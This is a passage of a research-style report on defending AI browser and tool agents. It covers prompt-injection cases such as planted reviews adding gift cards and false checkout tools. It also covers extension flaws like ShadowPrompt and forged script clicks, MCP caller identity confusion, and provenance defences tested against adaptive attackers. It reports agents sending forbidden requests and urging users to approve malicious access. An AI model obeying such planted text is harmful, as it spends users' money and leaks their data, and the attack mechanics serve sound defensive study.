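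His stronger defence was a gate at the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, such as a particular application and account or a particular webhook address. It then compares each request with the list. The agents still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs with the gate, and the service rejected every one. The service accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user's task named it.

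The zero is partly a result of the test design, since the attack tasks authorised nothing and the gate only had to reject everything. In a harder control, the agent was told to approve access to one workspace while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong workspace in all 5 runs, and the gate rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and submitted nothing in 8 runs.

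For real users, the list is hard to produce. Hossen's program recognised only two fixed wordings of an authorised task and treated every other task as authorising nothing. A shopper who writes "get the shoes and whatever else I need to look after them" has authorised some purchases, but it isn't clear which. If software interprets the sentence too broadly, the gate will admit a planted gift card, and if too narrowly, the shopper won't get the shoe polish. The service also needs to know that an agent is acting in the session and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter.

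### A script's click and a page's message

The clicks in those approvals came from the user's agent, but a browser extension can also mistake another program's click for the user's. Claude for Chrome has had three related problems of this kind.

The first became known as ShadowPrompt. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* credits researchers at the security company Koi with finding it. The extension accepted messages from any subdomain that matched a wildcard on its list of trusted addresses, and it treated prompts from those pages as if the user had typed them. An attacker could send prompts from a trusted address by exploiting cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an outsider run code on someone else's site. According to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patches ShadowPrompt vulnerability in Claude Chrome extension*, Anthropic received the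 report on 26 December 2025, and users need version 1.0.41 or later. Xcitium's *Critical Zero-Click Prompt-Injection Flaw Discovered in Claude Chrome Extension* describes how the update replaced the wildcard with a single permitted source.

In late April 2026 another company, LayerX, found that the extension still trusted the `claude.ai` origin without checking which script was using it, a flaw LayerX named ClaudeBleed. WebMCP has the same limit with third-party scripts, but here the script came from a second browser extension. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* reports that this second extension needed no special permissions to make Claude take private files or send emails. Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew of the problem and would fix it in the next version. In an article reproduced on longform.social, LayerX's Aviad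 Gispan called the resulting fix partial.

In May Anthropic stopped web pages from sending their own text to Claude for Chrome and limited them to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security then found that a forged click could start any of these tasks, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. The extension watched for clicks on a particular page element but didn't check `isTrusted`, the browser's flag for whether a click came from real input or from a script. Another extension with access to the page could therefore create the element, name a task and simulate the click.

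The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed that the check was missing. In the default mode, the forged click only opened the task, and the user still had to approve it. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. It also found that a setting in the address of the extension's side panel could skip the approval step, although only the extension could create that address.

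Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both. It said its work on ClaudeBleed already covered the forged click and a complete fix was still pending. It regarded the address setting as harmless because the extension used it only for tasks the user had asked to run unattended. The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July and reported that Anthropic had marked the internal report covering the fix as resolved before 9 June.

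Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later reported that no attack in one set of prompt-injection tests succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Those tests measure whether a model obeys planted text. The forged click would work with any of these models, because the mistake is in the extension's code and the model receives a genuine, pre-approved prompt.

Rejecting clicks that lack the flag would prevent this attack, and Manifold says it would take one line of code. The flag wouldn't help a shop distinguish the shopper from the shopper's agent, though, because many agents click through Chrome's debugging interface, and clicks sent that way generally count as real input.

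### Other browsers with trusted pages

Other browser agents trust web addresses, as Claude for Chrome does. *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, by the security company Varonis (updated April 2026), describes a similar design in Perplexity's browser Comet, in Atlas and in Microsoft Edge's Copilot sidebar. In each, pages on the vendor's own sites can send commands to a privileged part of the browser. Comet and Edge check which origin a message comes from, so an attacker's script running on a trusted site passes the check.

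Varonis simulated such an attack on Edge by impersonating the Copilot site, then called one of the sidebar's internal tools and copied text from a private GitHub page the user had open. Copilot's chat refused to navigate to websites at the time, but a command sent directly to the underlying tool worked. On Comet, Varonis used an internal tool to read a file from the user's computer. These simulations show how much an attacker could do after taking over a trusted page, but not that Perplexity's or Microsoft's sites had a flaw that would let an attacker in.

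Comet tries to identify where a prompt came from, because a link can contain a ready-made prompt and clicking a malicious link could otherwise make the agent act. It enables its agent tools only for prompts that begin in trusted places, such as the browser's address bar, and disables them for prompts that arrive in a link. This control worked when Varonis tested it, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a script on a trusted page, because the script can send commands to Comet's extension without writing a prompt.

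Varonis mentions one fix made during its research, for an attack that hid instructions in a page's title. It reports no change to the trusted-page design.

### Can the browser ask the user?

A request for confirmation helps only if the user can see what will happen and nobody else can answer it. In Choi and colleagues' attack, Claude in Chrome failed the first condition. Its prompt before each click showed only that the agent intended to click an element, so the shopper couldn't tell a link to more reviews from "Buy now". The coding agents gave more detail, but it came from the model's misreading of the page, so a developer would have seen a plausible explanation that a maintainer had recommended the command.

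The browser could build a better prompt from the request itself, without the agent's explanation. It can read the text of the real button the agent is about to click, or the arguments of the tool call. In the gift-card example, the shopper would see an item they hadn't asked for. The prompt would be less useful against the analytics company's false `checkout`, because the shoes, the address and the shop's origin would all look correct.

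WebMCP's draft includes a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that asks for the user's input while a tool is running. The shop's real `checkout` could use it to show the final basket and wait for an answer, even if the agent had already been misled. But the tool's author has to include the call, and someone writing a false tool would leave it out. The same is true of the hint that marks a tool as consequential.

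If the question appears as an ordinary part of the shop's page, another script can press the button, and so can the agent. A browser could draw the question outside the page and refuse answers from page scripts, extensions and the agent. It would also have to make sure that the approved action is the one that runs. Hossen cites research on agent frameworks that attached a person's approval to a different operation. Discussion of how to manage consent across several parties was still under way when Chrome for Developers updated its guidance on 1 September.

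Lee and colleagues didn't test their own version of such a prompt, and none of the attack studies measured how often real users would notice a forged request. The agent may also persuade users to approve before they see the prompt. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that Hossen's gate blocked, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access review. A user who followed that advice would press the button themselves, so a browser that checked for a human click would accept the approval.

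## What does the website or tool server know about who is calling?

A web server can usually identify the account behind a request, but not who or what in the browser sent it. The shopper's own order, the agent's order through `checkout` and an order sent by the analytics script all carry the same session cookie. Sites often block scripts from reading session cookies, but this doesn't stop the analytics script from sending an order, because the browser adds the cookie to the requests that the page makes to the shop.

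Browsers also add some headers that page scripts can't alter. The `Sec-Fetch-*` headers indicate whether a request came from the same site and whether a user's action caused a page to load. They help the shop reject requests that start on other websites, but they can't distinguish the shop's code from the analytics script, since both send requests from the shop's page.

If the shopper later disputes the gift card order, the shop's records can't show whether the shopper, the agent or a script placed it.

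### What the `agentInvoked` flag adds

WebMCP gives sites one extra clue for tools made from HTML forms. Before sending a form to the server, the browser fires a submit event that the page's code can inspect. According to Chrome for Developers' *Declarative API*, the browser sets this event's `agentInvoked` property to true when an AI agent triggers the form. Normally the user still has to click Submit, but if the site adds the `toolautosubmit` attribute, the browser submits the form as soon as the model invokes the tool.

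The shop could use the flag to show an extra confirmation page or to count agents' orders separately. But the flag doesn't identify the agent or its maker, and it has no connection to the shopper's request, so it would be true for both the shoes and the gift card. According to notes on a WebMCP talk from AI Engineer, the flag also doesn't record who filled in each field. A single true-or-false value can't show that the agent entered the address and the shopper corrected the postcode.

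The flag also exists only in the page. The shop's code has to copy it into the request to send it to the server, and any script on the page could have written the same value there. An agent that ignores WebMCP and presses the page's own button would presumably produce an ordinary submit event. A false value is therefore weak evidence that no agent took part.

### Inferring the agent from its traces

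To learn more about the caller, a site can rely on what the agent declares or try to infer its identity. The usual declaration is the user-agent string, which any client can copy. *Whose Agent Are You* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites the network company Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity got around sites' crawling rules by sending an ordinary browser's string.

A server can infer what is calling without the agent's cooperation. To test this, Kang and colleagues built a website of seven pages with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel. They ran six agents through it 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each. The server recorded the timing of requests, the HTTP headers and how each client set up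 its encrypted connection. A script on the pages recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes.

A classifier then predicted each visitor's identity. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the classifier misses a visitor or mistakes others for it. The averages leave out the crawlers, which were easy to recognise and would raise the first three figures.

| Evidence | Average for agents and people | Google's agent | People |
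|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Connection setup | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| HTTP headers | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI left almost identical network traces, so the classifier could separate them reliably only by how they moved the mouse and typed. Other agents were easier to identify. Browser Use sent 89% of its requests with combinations of `Sec-Fetch` headers that no real browser would produce, and Skyvern filled in text fields without any keystrokes.

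The classifier probably wouldn't get a perfect score on a real shopping site. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened, so some of the clues came from the design of the test site. The human volunteers all used the researchers' laptop, which made their network traces more uniform than those of real shoppers. Removing the features most likely to reveal a particular machine left the behavioural score at 1.00. But the classifier needed time to reach that score, and after three requests its combined score was only a little above 0.6.

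The network evidence would also be weaker for the agent in the shop example. Several agents in the experiment sent headers typical of headless Chrome, which runs without a window. An agent working through the shopper's everyday Chrome would send that browser's normal headers, so the shop could detect it only by its behaviour.

### How well behaviour identifies a model

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to use behaviour alone to identify the language model rather than the product built on it. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, using the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. The average F1 score across four sets of tasks was 0.75. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing.

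Short visits were much harder to classify. The average score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so a quick purchase might be over before the shop had enough data to classify the visitor. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, but training on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Detecting that a visitor was a model absent from the training data worked better than chance for most models, but not reliably.

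Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two disguises. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal visits, but retraining it on delayed visits restored most of that accuracy. Telling every model to follow a fixed browsing procedure cut the classifier's score on one set of shopping tasks from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. A site that keeps collecting examples and retraining its classifier can therefore see through simple disguises. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person in every layer at once would take substantial resources, but they didn't test this. Neither study tested an agent that adapts to the classifier.

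Any script on the page, including the analytics script, can collect the same traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the model can choose an attack that suits it. For example, a script could first identify the visiting model, then use the padded tool description from the June study only on Gemini and try a different attack on Claude.

### Signed requests

Agents can also identify themselves in a way that others can't copy. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, defines how a client signs parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies this standard to bots and agents.

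The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at its own web address. Before sending a request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of it, such as the shop's domain, together with the time of signing and an expiry time. The software attaches the signature, a list of the signed parts and an identifier for the key. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the signer held the operator's private key, and the signed parts have not changed since.

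That assurance covers only the signed parts of the request. If the signature covers only the shop's domain and the two times, someone who copied it could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired. The operator can prevent this by also signing the full address and a digest of the order's contents. Adding a number that the shop accepts only once would stop an attacker from resending the same order.

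With all of that in place, the signature on the gift-card order would still be valid, because the shopper's agent did send it. The shop would correctly identify the agent but be wrong about who wanted the gift card. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about authentication more generally, that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may perform the action for a given person or task.

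A missing signature is also hard to interpret, since the sender could be a person, a script or an agent whose operator doesn't sign requests. Fingerprinting is more useful against agents that conceal what they are, but it gives the shop only a probability that the sender is an agent.

When the agent calls `checkout` through WebMCP, the shop's function sends the order, so the agent's software has no request of its own to sign. The browser could sign whatever the page sends while the tool is running, but the analytics script can also send requests during that time. Unless the browser can identify which code made each request, it might put the agent's signature on the script's order.

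### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have had to decide whether the user or the agent's maker is the caller. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) describe in a legal alert. The appeal concerned claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and its Californian counterpart.

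In the first round of the case, the district court barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts to do so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The court also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated that preliminary injunction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that, on the facts before it, the user and not the AI tool "accesses" the website in the statute's sense. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to rule on how this law applies to AI agents.

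The opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes how Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon. Perplexity's servers therefore played a large part in determining each step. The court still attributed the access to the person who had directed the assistant, as Amazon's servers would do based on a session cookie.

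The ruling gives a shop in the Ninth Circuit less help from computer-access law if it wants to treat agents differently, and more reason to want a technical way of recognising them. The opposite ruling would have let a shop use that law to shut out an agent that its own customers had chosen. The case was about who accesses a site, not who should be responsible for an order that a planted review prompted. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the panel noted the limits of its holding.

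The decision didn't end the lawsuit. Amazon told Engadget that it disagreed, remained confident in its case and was evaluating its next steps (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

### When one caller's permission serves another

Websites at least tie a request to an account, which many tool servers don't do. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a separate program that holds credentials for other services and uses them when an agent calls one of its tools. If the server posts messages to Slack, Slack checks the server's credentials but can't identify the agent that made the call.

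Suppose the shop's staff connect an assistant to an MCP server that can refund orders. A manager signs in once, and the server stores the resulting token. Another program that can reach the server then asks for a refund, and the server issues it using the manager's token, which the program never sees. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

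They found three ways in which MCP servers handle authorisation:

| Pattern | What the server checks | What a second caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | Nothing | Use any tool |
| Cached authorisation | That someone authorised the server earlier | Use the access that person granted |
| Caller-bound authorisation | That this caller has authorisation | Nothing, until it gets its own |

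Huang and colleagues blame the way developers write servers rather than the protocol. MCP lets a server keep an authorisation for later calls but doesn't require the developer to limit it to one caller. In an ordinary web application, the front end sends the user's identity with each request. With agents, a language model sits between the user and the server, and developers can't rely on it to pass that identity on correctly.

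### How MCPAuthChecker finds the problem

A server with cached authorisation has a login function, so searching its code for one wouldn't reveal caller identity confusion. Huang and colleagues therefore built MCPAuthChecker, which examines each tool separately.

MCPAuthChecker first finds the point where a request to call a tool starts running the tool's code. This is hard because developers register tools in many different ways and some servers build the list of tools only when they start. It then traces the possible paths from that point to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. It looks for an authorisation check on each path and examines whether the check concerns the current caller or relies on something the server stored earlier.

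When the code alone can't settle that question, MCPAuthChecker runs the server, calls the tool through a proxy and checks whether the operation succeeds without a fresh authorisation.

Huang and colleagues applied it to 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and found insecure authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%). Their breakdown by type covers only 5,400 servers, so they seem to have counted the other 737 as having no problem. As a share of the 5,400, the 2,846 servers make up 52.7%.

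The headline also covers more than the refund scenario. In the breakdown, 1,279 servers had tools with no authorisation, and only 242 had tools that checked once and stored the result. The largest group, 1,639 servers, had tools that checked while running but relied on the server's memory or applied the checks unevenly. The groups overlap because one server can have several tools. Some servers in the largest group would confuse one caller with another, as happens with a stored token, but the breakdown doesn't show how many.

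An attacker can exploit an insecure pattern in the code only if they can reach the server, and some MCP servers run as private processes that only the agent's own software can contact. Huang and colleagues tested code in their own laboratory and did not measure live deployments. They separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

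As a fix, they recommend that the server create a separate session for each connection, tie the token and the caller's identity to it, and check every later call against it. But their sample code compares a name that the caller supplies with one stored on the server, so a caller who knows the right name would pass. The server would also need proof that the name is the caller's, such as a signature.

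### Which of these failures a browser agent can meet

A WebMCP tool runs inside the page, so a shopper's agent can call `checkout` without an MCP server. The shopper's session still resembles cached authorisation, because once the shopper signs in, the shop accepts requests from any code in the page.

The server problem applies directly when the agent controls the browser through MCP. Huang and colleagues found servers that open pages, click, type and take screenshots without checking who is calling them. If such a server controls a browser where the shopper is signed in, any other program that can reach the server can shop using the shopper's account. The shop would receive normal requests with the right cookie, and even a perfect fingerprint would identify the same automation software as usual.

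Many agents can use page tools and MCP servers in the same task, so a planted review might cause the shopper's agent to send a message through its Slack server. Tying authorisation to the caller wouldn't prevent this, because the server already identifies the caller correctly and the error is in how the agent attributes the instruction.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

A better credential would identify the shopper and the agent separately. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an internet standard, provides a format for this. The token's `sub` field identifies the person the request is for, and its `act` field identifies the party acting for them. If that party hands the work to another agent, the new token puts the new agent in `act`, with the earlier one nested inside. Another field, `may_act`, can identify who is allowed to act for the user.

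Suppose the shopper authorises a shopping agent to read orders, change the delivery address and pay. The shopping agent hands the payment to a second agent, which asks a third to file the receipt. If each agent passes its permissions on unchanged, the tokens look like this:

| Token holder | `sub` | `act` | What the token allows | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Shopper | Shopping agent | Read, change address, pay | Read, change address, pay |
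| Payment agent | Shopper | Payment agent, for shopping agent | Read, change address, pay | Pay for one basket |
| Receipt agent | Shopper | Receipt agent, for payment agent, for shopping agent | Read, change address, pay | Read one order |

Although every entry in the `act` column is accurate, the receipt agent can still spend the shopper's money. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing the permissions passed along it. Token exchange records who passed authority to whom, but it doesn't require the infrastructure to calculate a smaller permission at each step, though the service that issues the tokens may choose to narrow them. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

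Some of the shopper's limits may be lost before the first handover. The shopper wanted one pair of shoes, but a permission called "pay" has no field for the item or its price. Each agent may also rephrase the job for the next one. If a planted review tricks the shopping agent into adding a gift card, and that agent then tells the payment agent to "pay for what's in the basket", the payment agent can't tell that the shopper asked only for shoes.

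### Narrowing authority at each step

Muruaga proposes that infrastructure outside the model calculate what each agent may do. He describes an authorisation scope as S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted kinds of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that no one may combine. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

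S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three sets can only shrink, and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. Suppose the shopping agent may read, change and pay, with access to the orders, basket, address and card. The payment agent's role covers reading and paying, with access to the basket and card. The resulting permissions include neither access to the address nor the right to change anything, so the payment agent can't redirect the parcel, even if a review contains instructions to do so.

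Muruaga tested the design by inserting an attack call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate an attacker who had already taken over the model. On AgentDojo, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four settings. A further check, which compares each action with a task declared at the start, cut the rate of successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

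*Bounded Agents* leaves the details of a single call to other defences. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three agent-building tools: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the account or amount in a call is authorised. His own gate compares such values with limits that the operator sets and the model can't alter. In the shop, a list of saved addresses and a spending limit would block a delivery to a stranger, but a cheap gift card sent to the shopper's own address would pass.

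In Dantuluri and Sundi's reading (*Delegation Without Trust*, 2026), MCP's authorisation rules of July 2026 tie each token to one server, which stops someone from reusing it at another. But the rules don't narrow permissions at each handover or keep a record across a chain of agents.

Dantuluri and Sundi instead propose a broker that issues a new, short-lived token at every step, limits it to the subtask and ties it to the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker-controlled agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with the original token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker's tokens. Both numbers largely follow from the set-up, since the original token allowed everything and the broker's tokens allowed only the subtask. They do show that the damage needn't grow with the size of the system. The two work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

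In a browser, the broker's protection would depend on where the token is kept. The broker assumes that each agent has its own identity, which others can't present. When Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present the victim's identity, a stolen token worked. Two scripts on the shop's page have no separate identities, so a token stored in the page would be available to both. The protection would also depend on the agent using the token. If the agent keeps working through the shopper's signed-in page, it has all the powers of the session cookie, however narrow its token is.

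A well-kept chain of tokens would not expose the gift card purchase either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where content came from and where it went, and argue that a system needs both to decide whether to allow a call. A delegated token belongs to the first record. It would correctly show that the shopper had authorised the agent to buy things and that the agent had bought a gift card, but it would not record the review.

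## Can each tool call carry a trustworthy record of what caused it?

The agent's software can record which source supplied each argument of a tool call. It can also test whether the agent would still make the call if outside text had less influence on it. Both methods have a good chance of catching the planted review that adds a gift card, but they would miss the analytics script's false `checkout` because they rely on each tool already being correctly identified.

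### A graph of where arguments came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) represents this record as a graph whose nodes are the user's prompt, u, and the agent's tool calls, c₁ to cₙ. An arrow from one call to a later call means that the first call's output supplied an argument of the later one, and the arrow is labeled with that argument's name. An arrow from u means that the user supplied the value.

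Each argument a has a set of sources, s. The source function converts this set into the names of the tools involved:

src(cᵢ, a) = {tⱼ : cⱼ ∈ s} ∪ {user prompt, if u ∈ s}

Here tⱼ is the tool that the agent used in call cⱼ. Sequeira and colleagues also sort the tools that read data into two classes. The system's owner controls what trusted tools return, while outsiders may write what untrusted tools return. An argument's untrusted depth is the length of the longest unbroken chain of untrusted reads behind it:

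depth(s) = max over c ∈ s of d(c)

The depth d(c) is 0 if c is the user's prompt or a call to a trusted tool. If c is a call to an untrusted tool, d(c) is 1 plus the greatest depth among its arguments.

Suppose the shopper names a pair of shoes and asks the agent to send them to a pick-up point. The agent reads the shoes' reviews, and one review links to a list of pick-up points. The agent opens the link, finds an address and proposes a call to `checkout`.

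| Call | Argument | Source | Untrusted depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_reviews` | Item | Shopper's prompt | 0 |
| `open_page` | Link | `read_reviews` | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| `checkout` | Item | Shopper's prompt | 0 |
| `checkout` | Address | `open_page` | 1 + 1 = 2 |

For the address, the source function returns only `open_page`. The depth of 2 shows that other untrusted content had led the agent to that page. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the signature of an injection "laundered" through several reads. But an honest reviewer's link to a real pick-up point would produce the same depth, so the depth justifies suspicion but doesn't prove an attack.

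The graph relies on the agent's own model to report the sources. Agent-Sentry adds fields to each tool, and the model uses them to state where a value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs.

A review that fools the model about who is speaking may also lead it to report the wrong source for a value. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether the value appears in the source the model named, and also searches for it in the untrusted text the agent has read. The search catches exact copies but could miss an address the model has reworded. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks still rely on the model's reports, though less than they otherwise would.

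### How well the graph separates attacks from ordinary calls

Agent-Sentry examines only calls to tools that change something, such as sending a message or paying a bill. A classifier uses the graph, but no retrieved text, to allow the call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. A second check allows an ambiguous call if its sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, have appeared in earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources. A language model judges any remaining calls against the user's request.

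Sequeira and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. One is a machine-learning model that uses 17 features of the graph, and the other is a set of rules that combine 11 handwritten tests. They replayed recorded runs from seven agents in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related benchmark with coding, everyday and shopping tasks. These benchmarks yielded only 126 harmless runs, so the researchers also generated a set of 5,380 runs.

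| Runs used for testing | Classifier | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set, runs held back from fitting | Learned | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Larger set, runs held back from fitting | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, runs held back from fitting | Learned | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, runs held back from fitting | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after fitting on the larger set | Learned | 64.4% | 90.9% |
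| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after fitting on the larger set | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same runs used for fitting | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The abstract gives the figures in the last row. Sequeira and colleagues argue that these figures allow a fair comparison with rival defences, whose policies also cover the whole benchmark. The rows with held-back runs are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests.

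With the learned classifier on the larger set, Agent-Sentry blocked 90.3% of attacks on the shopping agent, the lowest rate of the seven agents. It also referred 15% of the shopping agent's decisions to the language model, compared with 3.1% for all agents together. The reason is that a shopping agent often takes legitimate values from product listings that outsiders wrote, so its ordinary calls resemble attacks. An agent that works on web pages would often have the same problem.

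The language model alone did almost as well, allowing 98.0% of harmless runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks, but only with a carefully tuned prompt. With an untuned prompt, it allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. The full system added an average of 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the language model alone. The graph may therefore contribute more to consistency and speed than to accuracy.

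The language model looks for instructions where a reader would expect ordinary content. Sequeira and colleagues warn that it won't reliably detect an attacker's account number in an invoice that otherwise looks normal. Such an invoice contains no instructions, and a legitimate invoice would leave the same trail in the graph.

### Rerunning the agent with weakened content

Text can also push an agent into a call without supplying any of its arguments. A review might persuade the agent to cancel an order whose number the shopper had typed, and the graph would trace that number to the shopper. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, look for this kind of influence by comparing the agent's behaviour with what it would do if outside content could inform it but not steer it. They define the control effect of the outside content on a call c as

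CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent makes the call after reading the original content, and p₀(c) is the probability after reading a version without the steering. A large difference means that the outside content drove the call. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a rerun as a substitute:

1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
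2. A second model rewrites everything the agent's tools have returned. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "Add a gift card" might become "The text states that a gift card should be added." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent's model chooses its next step again, using the same user request and earlier actions but the rewritten content.
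4. If the rerun produces the same call, AttriGuard lets the call through. If the rerun uses the same tool with different arguments, a language model decides whether the original call fits the user's request. If the rerun doesn't use the tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small, harmless differences from accumulating over a long task. The agent still works from the original text, because rewriting can lose details such as part of an address. When He and colleagues made an agent work only from the rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.6%.

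They tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, using four fixed styles of attack, and report that none of the attacks succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Flash they also compared it with CaMeL, a stricter design from 2025:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32.4 seconds |
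| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165.5 seconds |

AttriGuard also tells the agent to make independent calls together, which may help explain why completion rose on Gemini. On Llama 3.3 70B, completion fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, while the agent used about twice as many tokens and took almost three times as long.

He and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker beat AttriGuard in 4 cases on Gemini and 6 on Llama, and raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes on Gemini. MELON, another defence that compares the agent's behaviour under altered content, had stopped every fixed attack on these cases with Gemini, but the adaptive attacker beat it in 50. This adaptive test is much better evidence than the zeros in the table, although 61 cases is a small sample.

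The tests leave out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. In some of these, the attacker wanted only to change the agent's text. In others, the user had let outside content decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list in a file. In Hossen's webhook task, the user similarly asked the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a page listed. A rerun might well produce the attacker's call again, because the user's request supports it.

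### When a legitimate call looks like an attack

Legitimate calls also depend on outside content. If the shopper says "send them to my office", the agent may have to look up the address. That address then influences the order, but the shopper still chose the destination. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that defences can mistake this kind of dependence for an attack.

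They built 24 cases in which one necessary value could come from either the user's request or a legitimate tool's result, while the permitted action and its effect stayed the same. For each version they calculated a score modelled on CausalArmor, a defence that compares how strongly the user's request and the outside text support a call. They couldn't obtain CausalArmor's code, so they reconstructed the score from its published description.

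Moving the value made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases, whether Llama or Gemma calculated the score. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one also made the call look more suspicious, but changed the score less on average. No threshold cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised calls. At thresholds that flagged no authorised calls, the Llama score flagged 12 of the 48 unauthorised calls and the Gemma score flagged 18.

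That result doesn't transfer directly to AttriGuard, which tries to preserve facts when it rewrites text. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard separately on the same 24 cases, with 240 runs for authorised actions and 240 for unauthorised ones:

| Result in AttriGuard | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the rerun matched exactly | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the language model for a decision | 169 | 101 |
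| Blocked by the language model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

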